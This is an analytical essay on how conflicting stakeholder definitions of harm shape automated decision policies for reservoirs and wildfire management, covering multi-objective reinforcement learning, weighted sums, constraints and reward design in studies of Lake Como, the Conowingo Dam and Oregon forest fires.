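# Whose harm counts: conflicting stakeholder definitions of safety in automated decision policies for fire, water, power and fisheries

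## How a definition of harm enters a decision policy

A decision policy is a rule that gives an action for every state of a system. Its users apply it each time they must decide, for example, how much water to release from a dam at a given lake level and date, whether to fight a forest fire or let it burn, when to cut power to a dry hillside in high wind, or how many tonnes of fish a fleet may land next year. Public agencies and utilities now use computers to derive or test many such policies. Most policies in force are written rules that their makers tested in simulation. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program finds a good policy by trial and error, is still largely confined to simulation.

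People affected by a policy often disagree about what it should prevent. On a dammed lake, high water in spring harms households along the shore, and low water in July harms farmers downstream. Boat owners, power companies and fish have other needs. Each group can reasonably mean something different by a "safe" policy. A computer can compare policies only after someone has expressed these harms as numbers. There are many ways to do this, and some choices that look like technical details determine who is harmed.

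### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes. A process of this kind has states, which for a lake might be the water level and the date, and actions, here the amount of water to release. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. Next month's level is this month's level plus the inflow minus the release, and the uncertainty comes from the weather. A reward function scores every step. Finally a discount factor, written γ and usually a little below 1, shrinks the rewards that come later. The value of a policy is the total it can expect:

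V = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. If mountain snow affects next month's inflow, the state has to include the snow.

With a single reward, any two policies can be compared from a given starting point, because one has a larger total reward or the two tie. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes the case of several objectives, where the reward and the value are each a list with one number per objective. One policy may then do better than another on floods and worse on irrigation, and these values alone don't determine which policy is better overall.

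Two policies are easy to compare when one Pareto-dominates the other, meaning it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The results of the policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. Along the front, any gain on one objective requires a loss on another.

### A lake with two kinds of harm

In an invented example, a lake will stand at 120 units in spring if its dam releases nothing all winter. The shore floods when the lake is above 50 units. Two dry months follow with no inflow, and farmers need 50 units in each. Both figures of 50 come from a reservoir test problem in Pirotta, Parisi and Restelli (2014), *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Pareto Frontier Approximation Supplementary Material*, where one reward is minus the lake's height above 50 and the other is minus the release's shortfall below 50.

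The only decision is how much water to hold at the end of winter. Holding 100 units puts the lake 50 over the flood line and gives the farmers all they need. Holding 50 keeps the shore dry but leaves the farmers 50 units short. Holding 75 puts the lake 25 over the flood line and leaves the farmers 25 short. Holding all 120 is dominated by holding 100, because the flood is worse and the farmers can use only 100. The Pareto front runs from 50 to 100.

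Combining two harms into one number is called scalarisation, and its simplest and most common form is a weighted sum. This method multiplies each harm by a weight, with weights that add up to 1, and minimises the total.

| | Hold 100 | Hold 75 | Hold 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood excess | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Irrigation deficit | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Equal weights | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.6 on flood, 0.4 on deficit | 30 | 25 | 20 |
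| 0.4 on flood, 0.6 on deficit | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Sum of the squared harms | 2,500 | 1,250 | 2,500 |

Equal weights give every plan on the front the same score. The best plan is 50 units if the weight on flooding is 0.51, and 100 units if it is 0.49. A committee could bargain for months over whether that weight should be 0.1 or 0.4, but both select the 100-unit plan.

Squaring each harm before adding them gives 75 units the lowest total when the weights are equal. Changing the weights now moves the best level gradually, to 70 with a weight of 0.6 on flooding and to 60 with 0.8. But squaring treats the second 25 units of flooding as more harmful than the first 25, and the people on the shore may or may not agree.

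A third approach is a constraint. If the shore must never flood, the level cannot exceed 50, and 50 leaves the smallest deficit of the levels allowed. The farmers could equally ask for a rule that irrigation must never fall short, which would set the level at 100. No policy satisfies both rules. A constraint differs in kind from a heavy weight because, as Roijers and colleagues put it, any policy that breaks a constraint ranks below any policy that meets them all, however well it does on everything else. Holding 51 units would flood the shore by one unit and save the farmers one, but a "never flood" rule forbids this however heavily the farmers' deficit is weighted.

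Weighted sums have a worse defect than jumping between extremes. Suppose the middle plan is slightly less efficient, with harms of 30 and 30 instead of 25 and 25. Neither extreme dominates it, so it stays on the front, and it may be the plan that most people could accept. Yet no choice of weights will select it. If the weights sum to one, its score is always 30, while the extremes score 50 times one weight and 50 times the other, so at least one of them always scores 25 or less. On a graph with the two harms as axes, minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight ruler towards zero harm until it touches the last plan. The ruler can touch the corners of the front but not the dents, which are called its concave parts.

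Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who wants to dig where two minerals occur together, to satisfy clients with different interests, but the mixed site holds less ore, and no pair of prices makes it the best choice. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found a related difficulty on a simulated reservoir. They drew 30 sets of weights at random from the whole possible range and trained a policy for each. Most of the policies scored nearly the same, averaging about −1 for floods and −10.7 for water supply. A method that rewarded variety among the policies covered much more of the front in a single run. This was one small test problem, and some of the clustering may come from the units, since the supply scores were so much larger in magnitude than the flood scores, but that would still show that spreading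 weights evenly does not guarantee evenly spread outcomes.

### Bad years and average years

Choosing between policies at random is a way round the dents, but someone must then decide whether that randomness is acceptable. Suppose the lake's operator tosses a coin each winter and holds 100 units on heads and 50 on tails. Over many years the average harms are 25 and 25, both lower than the steady 30 and 30. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, note that such mixtures let weighted sums reach the missing compromises where random or changing policies are acceptable. Such policies may well be unacceptable for a dam. Hayes and colleagues describe a policy with some chance of opening the gates and draining the whole reservoir onto a town, and rule it out however good its other outcomes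 are.

The coin toss looks good only because an average doesn't show what happens in any one year. Policies that involve no chance can have the same problem. Suppose one policy leaves the farmers 10 units short every year, while another supplies them fully for nine years and delivers nothing in the tenth, a deficit of 100. Both policies have a mean annual deficit of 10.

The order of averaging and scoring determines whether the two policies get different scores. Suppose again that harm grows with the square of the deficit. If we average the deficits first and then square the result, the mean is 10 for both policies and both score 100. If we square each year's deficit and then average, the steady policy scores 100 and the other scores 1,000. The field calls the first method scalarised expected returns (the score of the average outcome) and the second expected scalarised returns (the average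 score of the outcomes). The order makes no difference with a plain weighted sum, which may be why it is easy to overlook.

The order of averaging and scoring can reverse a decision. When harms are squared, the coin toss's average outcome scores 1,250, which is better than the 1,800 for the steady 30 and 30, but its yearly scores average 2,500, which is worse. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is relaxed, early days make up for late ones, so the average journey matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. In water allocation, a treasury with reserves can accept a policy that does well on average, but a grower whose trees die in the tenth year cannot, because nine good harvests do not bring the trees back.

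### From the choice of objectives to the choice of futures

A definition of harm can enter a real study at many points, as research on Lake Como in northern Italy shows. The dam at the lake's outlet serves four farming districts and eight hydropower plants downstream, and the city of Como sits on the shore. Zanutto, Ficchì and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning of Multi‐Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies*, simulated policies for the dam using the weather of 1999 to 2018.

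A definition of harm first enters a decision policy through the list of objectives, and a harm left off the list can affect the result only by accident. Management of the lake has historically had two objectives, limiting floods and supplying water downstream. The researchers add a third, reducing the number of days with very low water, because low summer levels hurt navigation, tourism and the lake's ecology.

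A definition of harm also needs a threshold and a unit. In this study, a flood is a day on which the lake stands more than 1.1 metres above its reference level. Earlier studies used 1.24 metres, but Piazza Cavour, the lowest point of Como's shoreline, has sunk. The lower threshold cut the lake's usable storage from 254 to 220 million cubic metres, so protecting the same square now leaves less water for everybody else. Because the unit is the day, a day with a centimetre of water on the square counts as much as a day with half a metre, and a policy can improve its score by merging several shallow floods into one deep one.

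An exponent can act as an unstated weight. The model squares the daily supply deficit before adding it to the total between 1 April and 10 October, but adds it unsquared in winter. The researchers tuned this pattern to imitate the preferences of the lake's operator. This is a reasonable way to make the model realistic, but it bases the measure of the farmers' loss on past practice. The model treats the river as a constraint, requiring a flow of 22 cubic metres per second down the Adda to keep it in adequate condition, up from an earlier requirement of 5.

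A definition of harm also enters the policy through three more choices, which are easiest to see on the invented lake. The first is how to count harm over time. Flooding comes in spring and the worst irrigation deficit two months later, so a discount factor of 0.9 per month multiplies that deficit by 0.81. Equal weights previously favoured no plan, but they now favour holding 50 units, and the farmers lose because their harm comes later. A study that ended in spring would not count their harm at all. The second choice is the baseline. Holding 100 units does 50 units of harm to the shore if harm is measured from the flood line, but it is a benefit of 20 compared with releasing nothing, which would produce an excess of 70. The third is the set of futures used to test the policy, although the invented lake has only one.

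Hayes and colleagues describe how an engineer often makes these choices by trial and error. The engineer puts a large penalty on floods, a small reward on power and some penalty on unmet irrigation demand, trains a policy, looks at what it does, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. They object that this tests only a few of the possible compromises, and that it is "putting decision power where it does not belong: with the engineers".

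A well-known statement of the opposing view is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, which holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising one summed reward. Roijers and colleagues accept that one can often construct such a reward, for example by using the fall in house prices to price the loss of a view spoiled by a new railway. But they object that this asks people, or a committee whose members want different things, to weigh hypothetical trade-offs in advance, when most people find it easier to choose among actual alternatives. So they would compute the front first and let people pick from it. (Welfare functions and voting rules are more formal ways to choose.) This seems right, but the unit, the threshold and the list of objectives are already fixed in a front that measures flooding in days over 1.1 metres, and people can't change them by choosing among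 its points.

### A limit or an objective: the Conowingo Dam

The same concern can enter a decision policy as a constraint or as an objective, and studies of the Conowingo Dam allow a comparison of the two. The dam is on the Susquehanna River, about 16 kilometres upstream of Chesapeake Bay. It earns money from hydropower, helps supply water to Baltimore and Chester, and holds the water that cools the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. Since 1988 a federal regulator has required minimum flows below the dam to protect fish. In dry years there is not enough water to meet all these demands.

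*Many-objective reservoir policy identification and refinement to reduce policy inertia and myopia* (Giuliani, Herman and colleagues, 2014) defines six objectives. It measures hydropower in dollars. Baltimore, Chester and the nuclear plant each have a reliability objective, the average share of their demand that the reservoir delivers. Recreation is the share of weekend days between Memorial Day and Labor Day on which the lake reaches 106.5 feet, so weekday boating doesn't count. The river objective is the yearly average of the squared daily shortfall from the federal flow, with each shortfall expressed as a fraction.

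The river's sum squares each day's shortfall, so it gives severe shortages more weight than a plain average would. One day with half the required flow adds 0.25 to the sum, while five days that each miss a tenth add only 0.05 in total. The reliabilities are plain averages, so they would count these two cases equally. A cooling-water reliability of 0.85 could mean 15 per cent too little water every day or no water at all for 55 days, which are very different risks for a nuclear plant.

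The researchers needed the current policy as a baseline but had only public flow records. They assumed that Exelon, which runs the dam, maximises revenue within the federal minimum flows after the cities and the nuclear plant have taken their water. The resulting policy produced flows that closely matched those recorded downstream. Tested on 1999, a very dry year, it earned $79 million, gave the nuclear plant a reliability of 0.85 and left the lake too low for recreation on every summer weekend day. Its shortage index for the river was 0.023.

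They then ran the same policy through 50 synthetic years and kept the worst result on each objective. With only the set of futures changed, revenue fell to $39 million, cooling reliability fell to 0.63, and the river's index rose to 0.106. These figures are deliberately pessimistic, because the worst revenue and the worst river flow may come from different years.

The local commission for the river basin had already negotiated possible changes with the people affected. The talks centred on whether the 800 cubic feet per second that leak through the closed gates should count towards the minimum flow. In the simulations, counting the leakage automatically except from April to June, when fish migrate, was slightly better than current practice in every respect. Counting it only when the lake was very low changed nothing. Treating the federal flow as an absolute limit, regardless of inflow, did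 worse on many objectives because the reservoir could not supply that flow in a drought.

The negotiated options were all very similar compared with the range found by a wider search. Depending on which objective was favoured, revenue could reach $74 million, cooling reliability 0.97 or recreation 0.85, and the river's index could fall back to 0.023. These gains required a small loss of reliability for Baltimore and Chester, which, the researchers point out, can draw on other sources. That may be true, but the modellers were still judging whose shortage matters less.

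The Conowingo operator may never agree to treat the river as an equal objective. In a second paper, *Improving the protection of aquatic ecosystems by dynamically constraining reservoir operation*, Giuliani, Castelletti and Reed (2014) therefore kept revenue and water supply as the primary objectives and asked whether a better kind of constraint could protect the river. They started with the policies found using all six objectives and identified the parameters that best explained how the river fared, most of which concerned the time of year. They held these parameters close to their values in the policy that was best for the river, and let the search adjust the rest for the primary objectives. The resulting limit varies with the season and the state of the reservoir, and replaces a set minimum flow.

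One such policy raised revenue by $18.6 million a year over the modelled current practice, raised cooling reliability by 0.29 and cut the river's shortage index by 0.038. So a fixed minimum can be worse for everyone, including the party it protects. But this result comes from a simulation, the comparison is with a reconstructed policy, and harm to river life still means shortfall from the federal flow. Neither paper includes fish counts. The simulations also don't measure how easily a policy can be checked, and an angler with access to a flow gauge can check whether a fixed minimum is being met.

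Both formulas leave out some harm to Havre de Grace, a small town at the river's mouth that takes its drinking water from the Susquehanna. When the flow is low, salt water from the bay can reach the town's supply and corrode its pipes, but none of the six objectives measures this. The same objectives are now also a test problem for reinforcement learning researchers, available on a web page titled *Susquehanna*, with a decision every four hours and 2,190 decisions in a year. Anyone who trains a program on this problem adopts the 2014 choice of whose harm to measure.

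### Searching whole policies, or learning step by step

Both Conowingo papers used evolutionary policy search. In the six-objective study by Giuliani and colleagues, a policy is a smooth function that turns the date and the lake level into releases, and 32 numbers fix its shape. The search starts with 100 random lists of these numbers. It simulates the dam under each list in 50 futures drawn from a pool of 10,000 and records the worst result on each objective. To create the next generation, the program takes the policies that do well by Pareto dominance, mixes their numbers and alters some at random. It then simulates again with fresh futures, so a policy that survives for many generations has been tested on many different years. The researchers ran the whole search 30 times, for about 1.5 billion simulated years. The front they found may still not be the true one, because a better policy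 may lie outside the family of functions they chose, or the search may have missed it.

RL that learns step by step works on a different object. Q-learning, the standard example, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate a little towards

r + γ × (the best Q available in the next state)

where r is the reward it has just received. The policy then follows from the estimates: in each state, take the action with the highest Q. Fitted Q-iteration does this with a batch of recorded steps, fitting a statistical model to all the estimates together and repeating until they settle.

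The choice of algorithm can quietly exclude some people's idea of harm. The Q-learning update is correct only if the total reward is a sum of separate step rewards. The squared daily deficit used at Lake Como meets this condition because each day's deficit is squared separately. The square of the whole year's deficit does not, because the damage from one more dry day depends on all the dry days before it. Evolutionary search scores a policy after the simulated year is over, so it can use any quantity that a program can compute from the record, such as the worst outcome across 50 futures.

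Ding and colleagues tested how well step-by-step learners handle policies scored on their average outcome, and found several modified versions of Q-learning unreliable where chance affects the next state. They are unreliable because the right action in this year's drought depends on what the policy does in other years, and the learner has information only about the present run. Rules with a threshold, such as "never flood", add a second weakness because a small error can change which actions look acceptable. In one of their examples, an error of 0.5 in one estimate makes an action seem to meet a required minimum when it does not, and the user gets a utility of −94 when 5 was available.

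The Milan researchers who study Lake Como have moved from fitted Q-iteration towards policy search. In 2013 Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli published a version of fitted Q-iteration for reservoirs that approximates a Pareto front in a single run. The Conowingo papers used policy search a year later, and by 2016 members of the group had developed it into a general method for reservoirs with several objectives. Zanutto and colleagues prefer policy search because it works better for large systems. They also call it reinforcement learning (RL), because it too learns by trial and error in a simulator. Many researchers would reserve that name for methods that learn from individual steps, and the broader usage makes it easy to overestimate how much such methods have achieved on real reservoirs. Later work has compared several multi-objective RL algorithms on the dams of the Nile.

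The 2025 Como study searched for a release policy together with the inflow forecast it should consult and how many days ahead it should look. Short forecasts proved more useful than seasonal ones, which are less accurate but in principle cover more of what the operator needs to know. By the study's main measure, the new policies were 18 per cent better than policies without forecasts and 6 per cent better than those from an older method that picks the forecast first.

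That measure is the hypervolume, the size of the region of possible results that a set of policies dominates. Hayes and colleagues criticise it because it does not correspond to anything a user values. In their reservoir test, one round of training almost doubled the expected benefit to users while the hypervolume rose by 30 per cent. An 18 per cent gain at Lake Como is good evidence that forecasts widen the choice of policies, but the shopkeepers on Piazza Cavour cannot work out from it how many days of flooding they would avoid, because that depends on which policy somebody picks from the set.

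## Forest fires in Oregon: when to let a fire burn

When lightning starts a fire in a US National Forest, the manager has to choose between fighting it and letting it burn. A dam operator can release any amount of water, while the forest manager has only two actions, but the consequences of the choice last for decades. Fighting the fire costs money now. Letting it burn produces smoke and may kill valuable trees, but it also removes dead wood and undergrowth that could feed a larger fire later. (Power lines start fires too, but there the dispute is about when to cut the power.)

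Timber companies, home owners and wildlife biologists disagree about how much each of these effects matters. In *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC* (2017), McGregor, Houtman and colleagues recall the "Timber Wars" of the 1990s, when conflicts over forest management in the Pacific Northwest occasionally turned violent. They hoped to turn such conflicts into negotiations. Each group would put its own values into a simulator, compute the policy that best served those values, and see what that policy did to the forest.

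For most of the twentieth century, federal policy was to put out every fire as fast as possible. Houtman, Montgomery and colleagues (2013), in *Allowing a wildfire to burn*, cite a 1908 law that reimbursed the Forest Service for firefighting, which effectively removed the limit on its budget. In 1910, fires burned more than three million acres in the north-west and killed more than 80 people, and the public came to see fire as an enemy. Some fire ecologists objected that dry ponderosa pine forests need frequent small fires, which clear the ground and leave the large trees alive. In 1978 the government officially abandoned its policy of suppressing fires whatever the cost. Fillmore (2023), in *Towards a Theory of Default Suppression*, studied why managers still fight most fires, although US policy has allowed them to use wildfire to improve the land for over 50 years.

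### What one fire saves and destroys

Houtman and colleagues estimated how much letting a fire burn reduces the cost of fighting later fires. Their study area was 72,164 hectares of the Deschutes National Forest in central Oregon, mostly ponderosa and lodgepole pine. They generated 500 possible fires and simulated the century after each under 50 different sequences of weather and later fires. They ran each sequence twice, once with crews fighting the initial fire and once with it left to burn, and assumed that crews would fight all the later fires.

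On average, letting the first fire burn saved $2.47 million in later firefighting, in 2010 dollars. The largest savings came when a second fire started in severe weather, within a few years, on ground the first had cleared. After about 25 years, the fuel had grown back and most of the benefit was gone. The researchers also discounted future costs at 4 per cent a year, so a dollar saved in year 25 counted as 37 cents.

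They then roughly estimated the timber loss at about $18 million, or seven times the saving. With both included, letting the fire burn paid off for only 23 of the 500 fires. These were mostly smaller fires that stayed near the ground in ponderosa pine. Houtman and colleagues call the timber figure an upper bound because it assumes that the whole area is managed for timber and that nobody salvages burned trees. But even a third of that loss would exceed the average saving.

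### Simulating a century of fires

The 2013 study dealt with one fire at a time, but McGregor and colleagues wanted a rule for every lightning fire over 100 years. They used part of the same national forest, where managers aim to restore the landscape to the condition it is believed to have been in before Europeans arrived. Their map has about one million pixels, each with 13 variables that affect how fire spreads.

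In the simulator, a lightning strike starts a fire, and the policy chooses to suppress it or let it burn. One program simulates the fire's spread using historical weather records, a second updates the vegetation, and a third selects trees for harvest. Simulating a single century can take up to 7 hours, so testing one policy on 30 simulated centuries could take 210 hours, which is too slow for any group to negotiate with.

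The solution was a surrogate, a fast substitute for the slow simulator. The same five researchers describe it in a companion paper, *Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo* (McGregor, Houtman and colleagues, 2017). They first ran the slow simulator through one century under each of 360 simple policies based on fuel dryness and the date. At every fire, they recorded the results of both actions, including the one the policy had not chosen.

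To test a new policy, the surrogate joins pieces of these recorded centuries. It finds the recorded landscape from the same year that is most similar to the present one. It moves to that landscape, with the fire and weather recorded there, and uses the new policy to choose an action. Then it looks up the recorded result of that action and repeats the process from the new landscape, without using any record twice. Using another century's weather introduces no bias, because decisions about fires do not affect the weather or where lightning strikes.

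The surrogate measures similarity using summary figures such as canopy height, tree density and the number of pixels with heavy fuel, and does not account for where the fuel lies. These summaries make the search for a match practical, and in the researchers' tests the surrogate still reproduced typical outcomes well, even for policies quite unlike the 360 in its records.

### The policy and the search

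McGregor and colleagues wanted policies that the people affected could understand, so they used a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions. The first question is whether rain or snow will probably put the fire out within eight days. The next is whether the landscape holds more than a certain amount of fuel, then whether the fuel is drier than a certain level, and finally whether the date is close to the start or end of the fire season. Each answer leads to its own version of the next question, so the tree has two thresholds for fuel, four for dryness and eight for the date, and the computer can adjust all 14.

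The decision tree does not use the location where a fire started. A homeowner might well want crews to fight every fire near the houses and leave the distant ones alone, but no setting of the tree's 14 thresholds can produce this policy. The tree could have included location. In the companion paper, the researchers tested a policy that fights fires in only one half of the map, to imitate a landscape with buildings in one part, and the surrogate handled it well.

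To set the thresholds they used SMAC, a general optimisation program that Frank Hutter and colleagues published in 2010. It works in rounds:

1. The surrogate runs 30 centuries under each policy that SMAC wants to test, and their average total reward becomes the policy's score.
2. SMAC fits a random forest to all the scores so far. This is a statistical model, here made of 10 regression trees, that predicts the score of an untested policy and how uncertain the prediction is.
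3. SMAC looks for promising settings close to the 10 best known policies, and adds 10,000 random settings.
4. From these candidates it picks the five that look most worth testing and five more at random. It tests all ten, adds their scores to its records and starts again.

In step 4, "worth testing" has an exact meaning. If the forest predicts a score of μ with standard deviation σ, and the best score so far is f, the candidate's value is

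σ²[(z² + 1)Φ(z) + zφ(z)], where z = (μ − f)/σ

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density functions of the standard normal distribution. The formula gives the expected square of the improvement over f, counting any worse result as zero. A candidate predicted to tie with the best policy, with a standard deviation of 1, has a value of 0.5. A candidate predicted to do one point worse, with a standard deviation of 4, has a value of about 5.3 because it has a better chance of a large gain. The five random tests protect the search against a misleading model.

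Like the evolutionary search used for the Conowingo Dam, SMAC scores whole simulated runs, so it is RL only in the broad sense.

### Five rewards and four constituencies

McGregor and colleagues built their reward functions from five components:

- Suppression is the cost of fighting fires, which rises with a fire's size and duration. A fire left to burn costs nothing.
- Timber is the amount of wood harvested under existing forest regulations.
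- Ecology is a penalty for the squared difference between the vegetation and an official restoration target. The forest starts out too dense, and fire usually brings it closer to the target.
- Air quality is a penalty for each day of smoke, which the researchers justify by the complaints that home owners make.
- Recreation is a penalty for the squared difference from the forest that hikers and campers prefer, with old, widely spaced ponderosa pines.

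They combined these components into rewards for four constituencies.

| Constituency | What its reward includes | Best policy found |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Everything except suppression cost | Lets most fires burn |
| Timber | Harvest and suppression cost | Lets most fires burn |
| Home owner | Air quality and recreation | Suppresses about 80% |
| Composite | All five, added without weights | Lets most fires burn |

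"Politics" stands for a decision maker who does not have to pay for firefighting. The ecology component still favours fire strongly enough to keep this person from ordering more firefighting. The home owner wants less smoke, which favours suppression because fires left alone burn for longer, but also wants an open pine forest, which needs an occasional fire. The best policy found lets about a fifth of fires burn.

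The timber result is more surprising, since the 2013 estimate had timber losses far above the savings. *Interactive visualization for testing Markov Decision Processes* (McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues, 2017), which describes MDPvis, the group's web-based tool for inspecting such simulations, gives part of the explanation. In the simulation, letting every fire burn scored better than suppressing every fire, which was close to the opposite of normal practice. The researchers traced this to the harvest rule. The maximum allowable harvest depends on how fast the trees are growing, and young trees grow quickly after a large fire. After the researchers fixed some errors in the program, the harvest depended very little on fire policy, except when old trees that had stopped growing dominated the forest. A timber company with this reward has no reason to pay for firefighting, because it can cut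 about as much wood either way.

Timber revenue seems to have more than one defensible measure, although McGregor and colleagues write that market-based rewards like it have "a single defensible reward function". Two studies from their own group measured timber differently. Houtman and colleagues used the value of trees and land, so a burned stand was a loss. The later study used the permitted harvest, so a burned stand could be harmless or even profitable. The earlier study also considered single fires and offered its timber figure only as a rough bound, but the choice of measure is enough to reverse what a "timber interest" wants. The permitted harvest may be the right measure for a company that buys wood from federal land. A private owner whose trees have just burned would probably prefer the value of trees and land, and the MDPvis paper itself suggests that a privately managed landscape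 would make a more interesting problem.

### How far to trust the four policies

The researchers wrote all four rewards themselves to approximate what each group wants. They name wildlife biologists as a party to the conflict, but none of the four constituencies represents them. Ecology appears only in the politics and composite rewards, mixed with other concerns. This is an odd gap in a study that begins with the Timber Wars. A reward based on ecology alone would have been easy to run, though not very informative, because the best policy for any single component tends to be either to suppress every fire or to let every fire burn.

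The composite reward adds its components without weights, so their units determine how much each one counts, even though the sum looks neutral. If a smoky day scores −1 and a dollar of timber scores 1, a smoky day counts as much as losing a dollar of timber. If timber is scored in thousands of dollars, the same day counts as much as losing a thousand dollars of timber. Dollars, smoky days and squared differences in vegetation have no common unit, so someone has to decide how much of one is worth a given amount of another.

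McGregor and colleagues checked the surrogate against the slow simulator by running each of the four policies on it for at least 50 centuries. The surrogate's estimates were too high in every case. McGregor's team expected this, since a search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick one that is too high by chance. Each estimate still fell within the middle half of the slow simulator's results, which the researchers take as confirmation, but this is a fairly weak test because the results vary so much from one century to the next.

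Fifty centuries were also too few to show which policy was best for three of the four rewards. Only the home owner's policy was clearly better than all the others, including the simple rules of suppressing every fire and letting every fire burn. The paper concludes that timber and political interests "largely coincide". That may be true in this simulator, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that home owners would benefit from their own policy.

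None of the rewards, including the "home owner" reward, accounts for deaths or burned houses. This omission is easier to defend for this site because it is relatively far from concentrated housing. But the researchers suggest using the same method on other contentious problems, and near a town these losses would be among the first things people asked about. The rewards also omit injuries to firefighters, and including them would strengthen the case for letting fires burn.

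Adding a penalty for a burned town would not be enough. If such a disaster happened in one simulated century out of a thousand, a set of 30 runs would include it only about 3 per cent of the time, so the policy would look safe in most tests. The search would need many more runs, or a separate limit on the chance of disaster.

### Who used the simulator

The plan was for opposing groups to change the rewards and see the consequences. MDPvis shows how each variable changes over many simulated futures and lets the user change the reward and compute a new policy. But according to the paper about the tool, it is not aimed at "policy stakeholders", such as a home owner in the region. Designing for them would have limited what the tool could do for forestry experts, programmers and optimisation researchers.

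The test users in that paper were forestry economists who had helped develop the fire model and co-written the paper. Working with the doctoral student who had built the tool, they found serious errors almost at once. Simulated fires were not spreading east or south. Choosing a different action also changed the random numbers used to simulate the weather, so a manager could get better weather by trying different policies. Finding these errors was useful because they could have discredited a negotiation. But the test itself was not a negotiation, and none of the group's three 2017 papers describes a timber company, a home owner or an environmental group using the system.

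The companion paper says the team's "stakeholders in forestry" planned to use the surrogate for policy analysis. *A review of machine learning applications in wildfire science and management* (2020) later described the work as demonstrating how to build an interactive tool for fire managers. The wildfire reward in the public demonstration on the MDPvis website includes only timber harvest and suppression cost, so visitors cannot adjust it for smoke or forest restoration. The Deschutes study shows that researchers can compute a different policy for each definition of harm, but it provides no evidence that doing so helps people agree.

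### Newer programs that learn to fight fires

More recent RL research on wildfire has mostly shifted to how to fight a fire once someone has decided to fight it. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (November 2026) trains programs on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft share one reward, which is the negative of the area newly burned at each step. The simulation stops when the fire is out or after 100 steps.

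This reward settles the let-burn dispute before training starts because it counts every burned cell as a loss, even if the fire clears undergrowth and leaves the large trees alive. The savings that Houtman and colleagues found came from later fires, which this benchmark does not include. A program trained on it could become very good at stopping fires but could not learn that some of them should burn.

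Burned area is also the main measure in *Spatiotemporal Wildfire Prediction and Reinforcement Learning for Helitack Suppression* (2026), where a program learns to direct water drops from a helicopter. In the paper's example, 1,529 cells burned under the trained program and 4,931 under a fixed rule, and the program used less than half as much water. However, the fixed rule dropped water regardless of what the fire was doing, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the program would do against an experienced crew.

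Other researchers measure damage more directly. *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering* (2025) describes a program that directs a fleet of firefighting aircraft in a simulation of the January 2025 Palisades fire in California. Its reward is the change in overall damage, on a scale from −1 to 1. This is closer to what residents fear, although a single damage score still needs some rule for comparing an expensive house with a cheap one. Al-Husseini, Wray and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Hierarchical Framework for Optimizing Wildfire Surveillance and Suppression using Human-Autonomous Teaming*, give each map cell a value for the resources on it and try to limit their destruction. Their system plans by searching through possible actions during the fire rather than following a learned policy. It adopts the California state fire agency's goal of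 keeping 95 per cent of fires below 10 acres, under which a large beneficial fire is a failure.

Computing speed is less of an obstacle than it was for the Deschutes study. *JaxWildfire* (Çakır, Darvariu and colleagues, 2025) presents a fire simulator that runs 6 to 35 times faster than existing software and shows that RL programs can train on it. But deciding when to let a fire burn also requires modeling decades of regrowth and later fires, since most of the benefit depends on them.

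### The fire at the Grand Canyon

On July 4, 2025, lightning started the Dragon Bravo fire on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon. According to the Department of the Interior's *2025 Dragon Bravo Fire Significant Wildland Fire Review* (2026), the park superintendent chose two days later to "confine and contain" it, a strategy that aims to keep a fire within chosen boundaries rather than leave it alone. The fire burned about 145,504 acres. Montoya Bryan (2026), in *Federal review faults leadership failures in Grand Canyon fire that destroyed lodge*, reports that the park service let it burn for days before it spread rapidly. The fire destroyed the historic Grand Canyon Lodge, along with cabins and employee housing, and fighting it cost more than $141 million.

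The four Deschutes rewards would leave out much of this harm. None includes a destroyed lodge, and the politics reward would also omit the $141 million. In the Deschutes simulator, the manager decides only once, when the fire starts, and a fire left to burn costs nothing to suppress. At the Grand Canyon, months of expensive firefighting followed an early decision to hold back. A more realistic policy would let the manager reconsider each day as the wind and the fire changed, and would include the cost of changing course too late. Houtman and colleagues had already noted that managers may suppress one side of a fire while letting another side burn.

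The federal review blames the losses on weak leadership, poor preparation and poor communication, and calls many of the problems foreseeable and preventable. It found that managers did not readily use predictive tools. It also cites a delay of several days in using fire retardant (Associated Press, *Federal review blames leadership failures, poor communication for losses at Grand Canyon*, 2026). The park service had at first defended its decisions, saying that a sudden change in the wind went far beyond the forecasts. These criticisms are mainly about how managers handled one fire on a rim with historic buildings and staff housing, so they are poor evidence about a remote pine forest in Oregon.

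The Interior Department's new Wildland Fire Service has nevertheless drawn a broad lesson, telling Montoya Bryan that the department recognises the need for a "unified and aggressive approach to fighting wildfires". This is a clear move towards suppression, but it isn't a decision rule because it doesn't specify which lightning fires, if any, a manager may still leave to burn. Two experts from the review team agree with the review's recommendations but say that the published version contains unattributed changes, according to Firehouse's *Report Changes Criticized by Two on Team Probing Grand Canyon Wildfire* (2026).

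Managers also have personal reasons to prefer suppression. Houtman and colleagues list fear of liability among the barriers to letting fires burn. If a fire left to burn destroys a building, everyone knows who made the decision, but probably nobody will notice if it prevents a disaster 15 years later, when the manager may have retired.

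## Lake Ontario: shoreline homes, wetlands and shipping

The board that controls Lake Ontario has much the same problem as a manager who lets a forest fire burn, because people along the lake can see a flooded basement but not the deeper flood that might have come without the dam.

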